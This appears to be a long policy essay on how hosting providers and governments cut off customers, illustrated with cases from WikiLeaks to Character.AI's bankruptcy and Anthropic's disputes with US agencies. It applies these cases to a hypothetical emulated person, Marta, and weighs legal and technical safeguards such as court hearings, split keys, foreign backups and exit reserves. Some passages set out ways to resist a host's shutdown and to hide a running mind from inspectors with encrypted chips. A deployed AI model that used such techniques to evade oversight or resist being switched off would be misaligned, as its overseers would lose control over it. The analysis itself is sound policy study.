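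Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision. Its statement, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), cited several breaches of its terms of service, including the publication of material that WikiLeaks had no rights to. WikiLeaks did not believe Amazon's explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amazon may have enforced a genuine rule that it would have let WikiLeaks break if a senator's office hadn't called. Lieberman had no power to order the removal, and WikiLeaks had no official order to appeal.

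WikiLeaks didn't need to appeal, because it was online again from Europe after a morning of patchy service, as PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported the same day. A website can move that quickly because it is small and almost any host has room for it, whereas Marta would need to find 20,000 idle chips.

Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, had more trouble finding a new host. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler it would suspend service, and by 11 January the site was offline. Apple and Google had already removed Parler's app from their stores. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, Amazon had spent several weeks reporting violent posts to Parler, including calls to harm politicians and schoolteachers.

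Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. The judge rejected this argument because the next clause let Amazon end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the customer, and breaking the content rules gave it that right, according to her ruling as quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler*. On 21 January she refused to make Amazon restore the service, adding that the public interest did not favour forcing Amazon to host violent content, according to Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*.

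The lawsuit could continue, but by then Parler had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Parler returned with a new host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline. In March it dropped the federal case and sued Amazon in state court.

If Marta's contract had the same two clauses, the 30 days' notice would protect her only while her host had no complaint against her. If the law recognised her as a person, a judge would presumably worry more about her being stopped than about a website being stopped. Otherwise, the case would be a contract dispute between two businesses, as Parler's was.

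Microsoft took much longer to act against a unit of the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reason he gave was that Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

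According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, Microsoft never opened the ministry's files during the review and relied instead on its own records, such as financial statements and emails. This is encouraging for emulations because it suggests that a host can enforce some of its rules without reading their memories.

But the cut-off came seven weeks after the newspaper report, and the unit had apparently moved its data out of a Dutch data centre within days of that report, according to an excerpt from the *Guardian*'s reporting published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next. The Israeli military kept other Microsoft services, and Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked the company to suspend more of them.

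This customer, an intelligence unit that many people wanted to stop, left more smoothly than any other in these cases. A kidnapper with a stolen copy of Marta might leave just as easily once investigators started asking questions.

### A host that went bankrupt

Character.AI ran a service on which millions of people talked to AI characters. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service was still running and that it hoped to find a buyer who would continue it. It warned that it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. In the meantime, users could export or delete their data.

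The bankruptcy court approved the rules for the sale on 4 November and allowed two weeks for written objections. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets free of all claims as far as the law allowed. This is normal in American bankruptcies, because buyers pay more if nobody can pursue them for the old owner's debts.

Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the platform had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and that some users had discussed suicide with "therapist" characters. The company had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow that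 policy. According to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, the buyer would also have no duty to honour requests to delete data.

The first bidder for the app and its users' data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which its founders had registered one day before Character.AI chose it. Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge accepted the opening bid of $10 million only on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court had also ordered, at the states' urging, that an independent privacy ombudsman be appointed to examine any sale.

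Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million, a little over a dollar per American account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so that adults can keep using their accounts, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not move. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

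So far the users have lost no service, and public officials have won them some protection without each user having to hire a lawyer. An emulation could benefit from the same kind of help, but several of the protections would work differently for someone who lives on the platform. Exporting Marta's data would save her only if another host could run it, and deleting it would kill her. If the rule that protects children by leaving their accounts behind applied to her, it would leave her with a company that was closing down.

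The length of a bankruptcy would also be a bigger problem. Character.AI expects about 80 days to pass between its bankruptcy filing and the completion of the sale. At November's chip prices, running Marta for 80 days costs about $130 million, which a host that had run out of money would have to borrow. Its creditors might prefer to switch her off at once and sell the 20,000 chips, which would probably be worth far more than her contract. American law lets a bankrupt company reject contracts it no longer wants, leaving the other party with a claim for damages. Marta would then be one of the creditors, but somebody would have to restart her before she could collect.

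### Orders that reached private hosts

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies that provided services to Khan risked penalties. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

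Microsoft gave a narrower account. It confirmed that the sanctioned prosecutor had lost access to its services and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. In June, Smith added that Microsoft had never stopped or suspended services to the ICC as an organisation. These statements leave it unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected the account, but nobody disputes that the prosecutor lost it after the sanctions.

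Khan's main legal remedy was to ask the US Treasury to lift the sanctions. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government, on free-speech grounds, from punishing two American human-rights advocates who wanted to keep working with him, but the ruling did not restore the email account. The ICC's longer-term answer was to change supplier. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package. A company owned by the German government provides openDesk, which gave the court a way to escape the US sanctions.

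Sanctions and export laws can also lead a host to cut off customers it is allowed to serve. In 2009 the American company Bluehost cut off a group of Zimbabwean activists because it believed that US export controls required it to, according to Index on Censorship. It had been too cautious, and later reversed the decision. Such mistakes are predictable when a company faces large penalties for serving the wrong customer and loses very little by turning away a harmless one. Marta would pay enough for her host to check the law carefully, but a host might not take the same care with an emulation that lived on charity.

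The US government used export controls much more directly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, an AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary and said that no licence was required. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

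Anthropic was unlikely to get a quick remedy in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional, but negotiating is usually faster. The government achieved all this while holding only one of the five controls that matter to an emulation, the law. It did not own or pay for Anthropic's machines, and it did not need the keys.

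### Punishing a supplier that refused

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which it had supplied with AI under a $200 million contract signed in July 2025. The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused.

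On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received the notice by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. In this case, unlike the others, a supplier lost customers. Anthropic kept its computers, and everyone could still use Claude for anything other than Pentagon work.

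The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, after the original 180 days had run out, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude as a national security risk.

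On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises Anthropic's arguments, including that the department skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

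The case matters to emulations because a government could put similar pressure on their hosts. Suppose a ministry demanded access to Marta's memories and her host refused. The ministry could declare the host too risky for government work without taking any action against Marta herself. A host with large defence contracts might then decide that keeping one resident was not worth the trouble, and give her up under an ordinary clause in its terms of service. Marta would have no order to challenge.

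### When the government stopped paying

The suspension of US research grants in 2025 is the closest case to what might happen on public machines, because the government was paying for the work itself. In April, Harvard rejected the administration's demands about its admissions, hiring and academic programmes. Within hours, the administration froze about $2.2 billion of Harvard's grants, saying that the university had failed to deal with antisemitism.

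Harvard sued. In September, nearly five months after the freeze, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the university for its speech and had ignored the procedure required for withdrawing funds over discrimination. The government began restoring the funding later that month and appealed in December.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) got part of its money back sooner. Agencies including NSF suspended $584 million of its grants at the end of July. Researchers already had a court order against earlier cuts, and on 12 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that NSF was violating it and ordered the agency to restore UCLA's grants. The university's grants from the National Institutes of Health stayed suspended until late September. NSF also leads NAIRR, so it is the agency most likely to run Marta's allocation in the United States.

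In March the administration cancelled $400 million of Columbia's grants and contracts. Columbia settled in July, agreeing to pay more than $200 million and accept changes to how it was run in return for access to most of the funding. An emulation would face the same choice with its existence at stake, and would be less able to hold out than a university with a large endowment.

In August 2025, the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. In a dispute over NIH grants, it decided five to four that researchers challenging the termination of their grants probably had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can order the government to pay money it owes, but it generally cannot order an agency to keep a grant going. A laboratory can use the money to restart its work. If a court treated Marta's place on a public machine as a grant, it might find that the government had wrongly switched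 her off, but award damages to her estate instead of ordering the government to run her again.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who decided | How long it lasted | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Amazon, after contact from a senator's office | A morning of patchy service, but Amazon did not take it back | Move to European servers |
| Parler, 2021 | Amazon | About five weeks offline | Sue, unsuccessfully, then find another host |
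| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | No announced end | Move its data, which it had already done |
| Character.AI, 2026 | The company and a bankruptcy court | No interruption so far | Export data, or rely on the states' objections |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US president, through sanctions on a Microsoft customer | No announced end | Use a Swiss provider, or ask the Treasury for relief |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | US Commerce Department | 19 days | Negotiate, with little access to the courts |
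| Pentagon designation, 2026 | US defence department | Since March | Sue in two courts, with opposite results so far |
| Research grants, 2025 | US president and federal agencies | About two weeks to five months for Harvard and UCLA | Sue or settle |

Governments made the decision in four of these cases. In two of them, the ICC prosecutor's account and Anthropic's models, they neither owned the service nor paid for it. WikiLeaks may be a third example, if the senator's intervention affected Amazon's decision. So keeping Marta on a private company's machines would not put her out of the government's reach. A foreign host might, since the sanctioned prosecutor could still get email from a Swiss company and, as described earlier, some foreign-owned internet providers resisted orders to shut down. But most of the world's largest clouds belong to American companies, and a host with enough chips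 for Marta would probably have bought them from an American company.

The companies in the first three cases had reasons that many people would accept, such as stopping threats of violence or mass surveillance. None of them removed a customer just because someone else would pay more for the hardware, which is the form of corporate capture an emulation might fear most. This is weak reassurance, because refusals over price rarely become news. A public host can also refuse people quietly, as when a reviewer turns down a NAIRR proposal in private, without the worldwide headlines that followed Amazon's removal of Parler.

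The selection is also lopsided because every case involves an American company or the US government. A country with weaker courts could have a much worse history that is harder to see. Customers with good lawyers and friends in the press are also more likely to leave a record.

### Would public ownership have helped?

If the US government had hosted Parler or WikiLeaks, it would have found them harder to remove than Amazon did. The First Amendment restricts what the government can do to people because of their speech, but does not restrict Amazon. Parler could have argued about its right to speak instead of about clause 7.2 of a contract. The government could still have acted against illegal threats, and it would probably never have agreed to host a site that was publishing government secrets. Public ownership therefore seems to help people who already have hosting more than people who are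 applying for it.

Public provision would also have made a sale like Character.AI's much less likely. A federal agency cannot file for bankruptcy, and no creditor can auction its files. But it can lose its budget, and a legislature can close it without finding a buyer to continue the service.

But in the cases where the government itself wanted someone cut off, government ownership of the machines would have made that easier. If the ICC prosecutor's email had been on machines owned by the US government, the president would not have needed Microsoft to comply, and no company could have given an account that differed from the official one. Similarly, the Commerce Department could have withdrawn a model from a federal data centre by instructing the operator, without using export controls. Machines owned by the Dutch government or the ICC would have been safer for the prosecutor, though they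 might still have depended on American software.

The Pentagon dispute shows most clearly what a private host can add. Anthropic refused a demand, explained why in public and took the government to court. Unless the law protected their independence, the director of a public data centre who refused the same demand could expect to lose the job, and a successor could carry out the order the next day. Private ownership meant the government faced an opponent with money and a reason to fight, though it did not stop the Pentagon from punishing Anthropic. Amazon's treatment of WikiLeaks suggests that not every company would resist as Anthropic did.

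Microsoft's decision about Unit 8200 is the hardest to judge. If a government had owned the data centre, ending the service would have been a matter of foreign policy, and protests by staff and journalists might have had less effect. An ally's army would have been less likely to lose its service, and perhaps an emulation whom the public disliked would have been too.

The grant cases suggest that public provision makes decisions easier to challenge, because government agencies must follow constitutional rules and published procedures that private hosts can ignore. Harvard won on those grounds, whereas Parler could rely on almost nothing except its contract. But Harvard had to wait five months, during which its laboratories went without the money.

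Marta would therefore need a right to keep running until a judge decides her case. Character.AI's users have had something like that in practice, because the service has stayed online while the states argue about the sale. At November's chip prices, keeping Marta running through a case as long as Harvard's would cost about $231 million, and the law would have to require someone to pay it.

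## Tests of safeguards: whether law and engineering can bind a public host

No country has a law that keeps an emulation running while a court hears its case. The closest American precedents concern welfare payments and household electricity. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give people on welfare a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone with no other income can't wait for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those recipients could apply for welfare in the meantime. Marta, the emulated translator, would have no other support, so *Goldberg* fits her case better.

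The electricity cases favour a public host over a private one. In 1978 the Court ruled against a city-owned utility in Memphis that had cut off a family without telling them how to dispute their bill. Four years earlier it had rejected a similar claim against a private company in Pennsylvania, because the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure binds governments, not ordinary companies. Marta could therefore make an argument against a public host that would fail against a private one, provided the law counted her as a person. A statute could settle that, but a later legislature could repeal it. In 1960 the Court allowed Congress to take away the Social Security pension of a deported immigrant who had paid into the system for 19 years.

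A hearing is of little use to Marta if the judge can only award money afterwards. A recent case about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is encouraging on this point. On 25 August 2025, President Trump declared Lisa Cook, one of its governors, removed from office over allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. On 9 September a judge ordered that she stay in office, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, would have to wait until the case was over. The majority thought such a rule would significantly interfere with the bank's independence.

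Fifteen days passed between Cook's removal and the judge's order. Marta could have been switched off for that long, so a law for emulations should require the host to get a court's permission before switching one off. It should also tell judges how to weigh the harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the government keep two members of federal employment boards out of office during their lawsuits, because it thought a wrong reinstatement would hurt the government more than a wrong dismissal would hurt the officials. A judge who regarded Marta as equipment could likewise decide that wrongly making the host spend $594 million a year to run her would do more harm than wrongly switching her off.

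### Directors who can say no

Many disputes would never reach a judge if the host's directors could refuse an improper order without losing their jobs. Central banks are the best-studied attempt to give public officials that freedom. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. Industrial countries with stronger legal protection tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal protection made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina averaged nearly one new governor a year between 1950 and 1989.

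High inflation may itself get governors dismissed, so the study does not prove that turnover causes inflation. Because of the study, Marta still has good reason to ask how many of a host's directors have finished a term, as well as how long the term is. President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors in the 20 months to March 2021, the last of them two days after an interest rate rise.

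An outside court can help. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the governor of the country's central bank from doing his job. EU law lets such governors appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of wrongdoing. Latvia's government could not replace those judges or repeal the law on its own. If a treaty bound the host, Marta would have the same advantage, though she would need a much faster court.

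American federal law has moved the other way. On the day it decided Cook's case, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent and that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar boards at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

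The majority relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to two early national banks that the founders had kept out of politicians' hands. A public data centre has no such predecessor. Its lawyers could instead argue that it doesn't exercise executive power, which the Court described as carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties by regulating them, suing them or judging their disputes. A host that only ran computers would do none of these things, but evicting a resident looks a lot like judging a dispute, so the directors of a federal host could not count on keeping their jobs. The ruling doesn't bind state governments, so California could still protect the directors of its own cluster.

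Congress could also write rules about how a board acts. The Congressional Research Service mentions two that the Court has never questioned in principle, a minimum number of members present and a supermajority for decisions. These rules would help protect Marta if the host needed a vote to suspend her, because she would keep running if the board had too few members to meet. But if she needed a vote to renew her place, a president could end her life by dismissing enough members to prevent the board from meeting. It would be safer still to give the decision to federal judges, whom the president cannot dismiss.

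Cook's experience since June shows that a right to fair procedure may guarantee little. The Paul, Weiss law firm's memo *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* lists the minimum she was owed before removal: an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. The Court also said that cause must mean unfitness for the post, not just a wish for a more agreeable replacement. But it left the facts of her case to the lower courts, and the chief justice noted that nothing stopped the president from trying again to remove her.

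The president did so within weeks. A White House aide wrote to Cook in August, largely repeating the old allegations and giving her until 26 August to answer (Tucker and Wiseman, *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). In October the president set up a committee to investigate her and called a White House hearing for 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook declined through her lawyers to appear because she thought the process unfair and the outcome already fixed (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). She was still in office more than a year after the first letter, which is a success for the law. But the people judging Cook's case answer to the president, who wants her gone, and a minister who wanted Marta's place could set up the same kind of committee.

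### Two captured broadcasters

Protected terms can also entrench a ruling party's appointees. After winning two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, created a Media Council to oversee broadcasting. Its members served nine-year terms and were elected by a two-thirds vote, which made them very independent on paper, but Fidesz had enough votes to choose all of them. The staff of the public broadcasters moved to a fund under the council's chair, and about 1,000 of them lost their jobs in 2011. A government that designed a host for emulations could fill its first board in the same way, and the long terms would stop the next government from fixing the problem. Staggered terms and several appointing bodies would make this harder, unless one party controlled all of those bodies.

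Polish governments moved faster to take control of the public broadcasters. At the end of 2015 a new majority, led by the Law and Justice party, passed a law that ended the directors' terms early and let the treasury minister pick their successors. A year later the Constitutional Tribunal found that parliament had wrongly excluded the constitutional broadcasting council from appointments, but the government's appointees stayed in place. When a rival coalition took power in December 2023, its culture minister bypassed the appointments council that Law and Justice had set up and used the state's rights as sole shareholder to replace the directors. The public news channel went off the air for several days. After the president vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the minister put the companies into liquidation, which kept them operating under people he had chosen.

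The second government said it was restoring impartial news, and many Poles agreed. But it used the state's ordinary rights as an owner to get round the special rules Parliament had written on who could appoint the directors. A state that owned Marta's machines would have the same rights, and could use them to get round rules meant to protect emulations.

### Money that a government cannot take back

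American public broadcasting had a financial safeguard that a host might copy. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting passed federal money on to stations. Congress usually approved this money two years in advance, so that politicians angry about a programme could not retaliate straight away. In June 2025 the president asked Congress to cancel the $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years. Both chambers had agreed by 18 July, with simple majorities. The corporation dismissed most of its staff that autumn, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

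The advance funding provided about six extra weeks. The national networks, NPR and PBS, stayed on the air because most of their money came from other sources. A host funded entirely by the Treasury would not have that protection.

Funding from outside the annual budget lasts longer only if the official who can request it chooses to do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, draws its funds from the Federal Reserve without a vote in Congress. In a 2020 ruling that the law firm Paul, Weiss describes as a step towards *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by the president requested none of the available money for the next quarter, which required no action by Congress.

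An endowment of about $15 billion could permanently cover the $594 million a year for Marta if it earned 4% a year after inflation. But a government might protect the capital and still withhold the income. Alaska's constitution forbids spending the capital of the state's oil fund, and for decades the fund's earnings paid every resident a yearly dividend under a formula in state law. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the legislature still had to appropriate the money each year, despite the formula.

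Marta would be better off if the endowment belonged to a private trust, since governments that respect property have to pay for what they take. Other governments find ways to avoid paying. In 2010 and 2011 Hungary took over about $14 billion of private pension savings by threatening people with the loss of future state pension rights if they refused to hand their savings over. A trust in another country would be harder for the government to seize.

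### What encrypted chips can hide

Legal safeguards depend on somebody noticing a breach, and a host that reads Marta's memories may leave no trace. Engineers therefore try to make such reading impossible. With confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's data in a protected area that the machine's operating system cannot read, and encrypts whatever leaves that area. Nvidia's H100 supports this. Before the keyholder sends Marta's key to a machine, the chip produces a signed report of the software it is about to run. The keyholder releases the key only if the report shows the approved version. A host that had added a program for copying her would fail this check.

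Marta needs about 2,500 servers with eight chips each, and all of them would have to pass. They would also have to encrypt the messages they exchange 10,000 times a second, so hiding her from the host might slow her down. The scheme also requires her to trust the manufacturer instead of the host, because the manufacturer's secret signing keys make the reports believable. A government with power over Nvidia might get help from the company that the host could not.

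Physical access is a bigger weakness. In 2025 several university teams showed that people who could handle a server directly could defeat confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing no more than about $1,000. The manufacturers replied that they had not designed the products to resist such attacks. That answer is reasonable for a bank renting space from a large cloud company, which has little reason to attack its customers' machines, but it offers little reassurance to someone who fears the owner of the building. Confidential computing would still protect Marta against a curious technician working remotely and against many thieves.

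Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip, because the computer works on encrypted numbers and never decrypts them. But it is typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computation, and the encrypted numbers take up far more memory, when memory is already what makes an emulation so expensive. At a ten-thousandth of normal speed, one second of Marta's life would take nearly three hours to run.

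Better encryption would also make it harder to protect other emulations. A kidnapper who ran a stolen copy of Marta on encrypted chips could hide her from both an honest host and the digital inspectors that Bostrom and Shulman propose. One compromise would be to let inspectors unlock a running mind only if several independent keyholders agree.

### Keys in several hands

Splitting a key among several people is a reliable technique. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do it with simple geometry. In the two-person version, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person holds a different point elsewhere on the line. One person learns nothing about the key from a single point, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two people can combine their points to work out the line and therefore the key. To require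 three people, the keymaker uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and the same method extends to larger numbers.

If five people hold shares of the key and any three can restore it, a thief has to win over three of them, and Marta is locked out only if three refuse or lose their shares. If each holder has an independent 5% chance per year of refusing or losing the share (an invented figure), the chance that at least three do so in the same year is about 0.1%. If all five shares were required, the chance of a lockout that year would be about 23%.

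The cryptographers' international association made the second mistake in a 2025 election, when it split the key to the votes among three trustees and required all three parts to read the result. One trustee lost a part, so the association had to vote again. It then changed the rule to two out of three. A better precedent is the master key for the internet's system of addresses, which has relied on volunteers from many countries since 2010. Any three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site can open the equipment there. In 2020, a ceremony to use the key started four days late because a safe would not open, but the addresses kept working.

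Split keys can stop a host from secretly starting a second Marta from her stored file. They give less protection to the Marta who is already running, because the chips need the working key all the time. If all five keyholders live in the same country, they may also receive the same court order at the same time, so at least three should live elsewhere.

### Copies abroad

Governments already store copies of their records in other countries. Estonia keeps its most important databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. A 2017 agreement protects the site much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's police cannot enter without permission. A week before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to allow state data to leave the country, and it moved more than 10 petabytes to Amazon's cloud that year. Marta's complete file would be about 4 petabytes before engineers delete any synapses to save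 memory.

Public hosts do not always take this precaution. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. Officials had kept no other copy because the system was too big to back up. Marta's file would be nearly five times as big, but at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a copy would cost about $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of running her. A law could require the host to send a new copy abroad every week, so that she would lose at most a week of memories in a fire.

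A copy stored abroad also weakens a blackmailer, who can no longer threaten to destroy her completely. As the earlier example of host failures suggested, whoever stores the copy should not also hold the keys.

### The power switch

None of these technical measures stops an operator from switching off the power. Encryption controls who can read the data, which stays secret even when the chip has no power. Split keys control who can restart a stored file, and copies make it possible to restart the emulated mind elsewhere. Makers of confidential-computing chips say they do not promise to keep a program running if the machine's owner wants it to stop.

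Marta could not supply her own electricity either. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,500 of them need about 25 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. Batteries could power the site for minutes, and generators could run it for as long as somebody delivered fuel, but whoever guarded the generators could also turn them off.

Engineering can at least make a shutdown visible. Marta's software could send a signed message every minute to observers in several countries, who would raise the alarm if the messages stopped. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in a similar way. When Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras in 2022, the agency could not prevent it, but the removal was public knowledge within days. A public host that cares about its reputation might hesitate to switch off an emulation if observers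 would notice within a minute, though a host that wanted to frighten other emulations might welcome the publicity.

### The price of an exit

If the host stops Marta, or she wants to leave before it can, she has to move. A 400-gigabit-per-second link would transfer a 4-petabyte file (3.2 × 10^16 bits) in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. She could keep running for most of that time if the host first sent a saved copy and then paused her to send whatever had changed.

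The move works only if about 20,000 processors are free at the destination. Keeping them free all year would double the cost of running her, adding $594 million at November's prices or $350 million at $2 per chip-hour. If ten emulations shared one reserve, each would pay an extra $59 million or $35 million, adding a tenth to its running cost.

The cheaper version works only if the members don't need the reserve at the same time. Suppose each of the ten has an independent 5% chance per year of losing her host and then occupies the reserve for a year. When Marta needed it, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine was already using it. If members who lost their hosts found permanent ones within three months, the chance would fall to about 11%. The members should also run at different sites. If five of them shared a site and it closed, they would all need the reserve at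 once, and each could run only one day in five.

Someone other than the old host has to start the move. The reserve could restart Marta from her latest copy whenever her signed messages stopped for, say, a day. But if the old host had only cut her connection, it would still be running the original. There would then be two Martas, and the original would be a prisoner who might never learn that the other existed. Requiring proof that the original had stopped would avoid this, but it would let a hostile host delay the rescue indefinitely by withholding that proof.

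A reserve should be funded before anyone starts the emulation. Chomanski points out that airline passengers choose to depend on a pilot, whereas an emulation cannot agree to its dependence before it exists. This objection is weaker for the first copy of an adult who volunteers for scanning, because that person can inspect the safeguards and decide whether they are good enough. It applies fully to copies that a host makes later without asking. A law could forbid a host to start anyone, original or copy, until the money for that person's exit was in a trust the host did not control.

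Even with an exit, Marta would depend on several people under every arrangement. The table lists those who could stop her or prevent her from restarting.

| Control | Private cloud | State-owned and state-run | Public purchase of private time | User-owned commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and power | The company's operators, or its electricity supplier | The agency's operators, or a minister who can replace them | The company's operators, or its electricity supplier | Staff hired by the members, the electricity supplier, or a lender who repossesses the chips |
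| Schedule | The company | The allocation committee | The company, within the terms of the public contract | A majority of members, unless the rules protect each member's right to run |
| Stored copy and keys | The company, or enough outside keyholders to block a restart | The government, or enough outside keyholders to block a restart | Whoever the contract names as keyholder | Enough members to block a restart |
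| Money | Her patron, or the company by raising its price | The legislature, or an official who declines to draw the funds | The legislature, when the contract ends or sooner if it cancels the money | Her patron, or the other members if they refuse to cover her share |
| Law | The government, by an order to the company | The government, by an instruction to its own staff | The government, by an order to the company | The government, by an order to the staff or by denying emulations the right to own property |
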